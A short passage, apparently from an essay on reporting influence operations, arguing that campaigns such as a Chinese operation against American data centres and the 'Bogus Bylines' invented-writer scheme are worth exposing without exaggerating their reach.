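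An operation can also be worth exposing before it has persuaded anyone. OpenAI argued this in June 2026 about a Chinese campaign against American data centres. It found no evidence of meaningful spread beyond the campaign's own activity, but thought the case important because it showed which arguments the operators were testing. OpenAI was a target of that campaign, so it had its own reasons to publicise it. The argument is stronger for Bogus Bylines because its operators had found a weakness in how small outlets check their contributors, and others could use that weakness for something more harmful than a column about war costs.

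Concern about exaggeration is a good reason to be careful with numbers. Reporters can name the invented writers and explain how their articles got published without suggesting that two million people read them.
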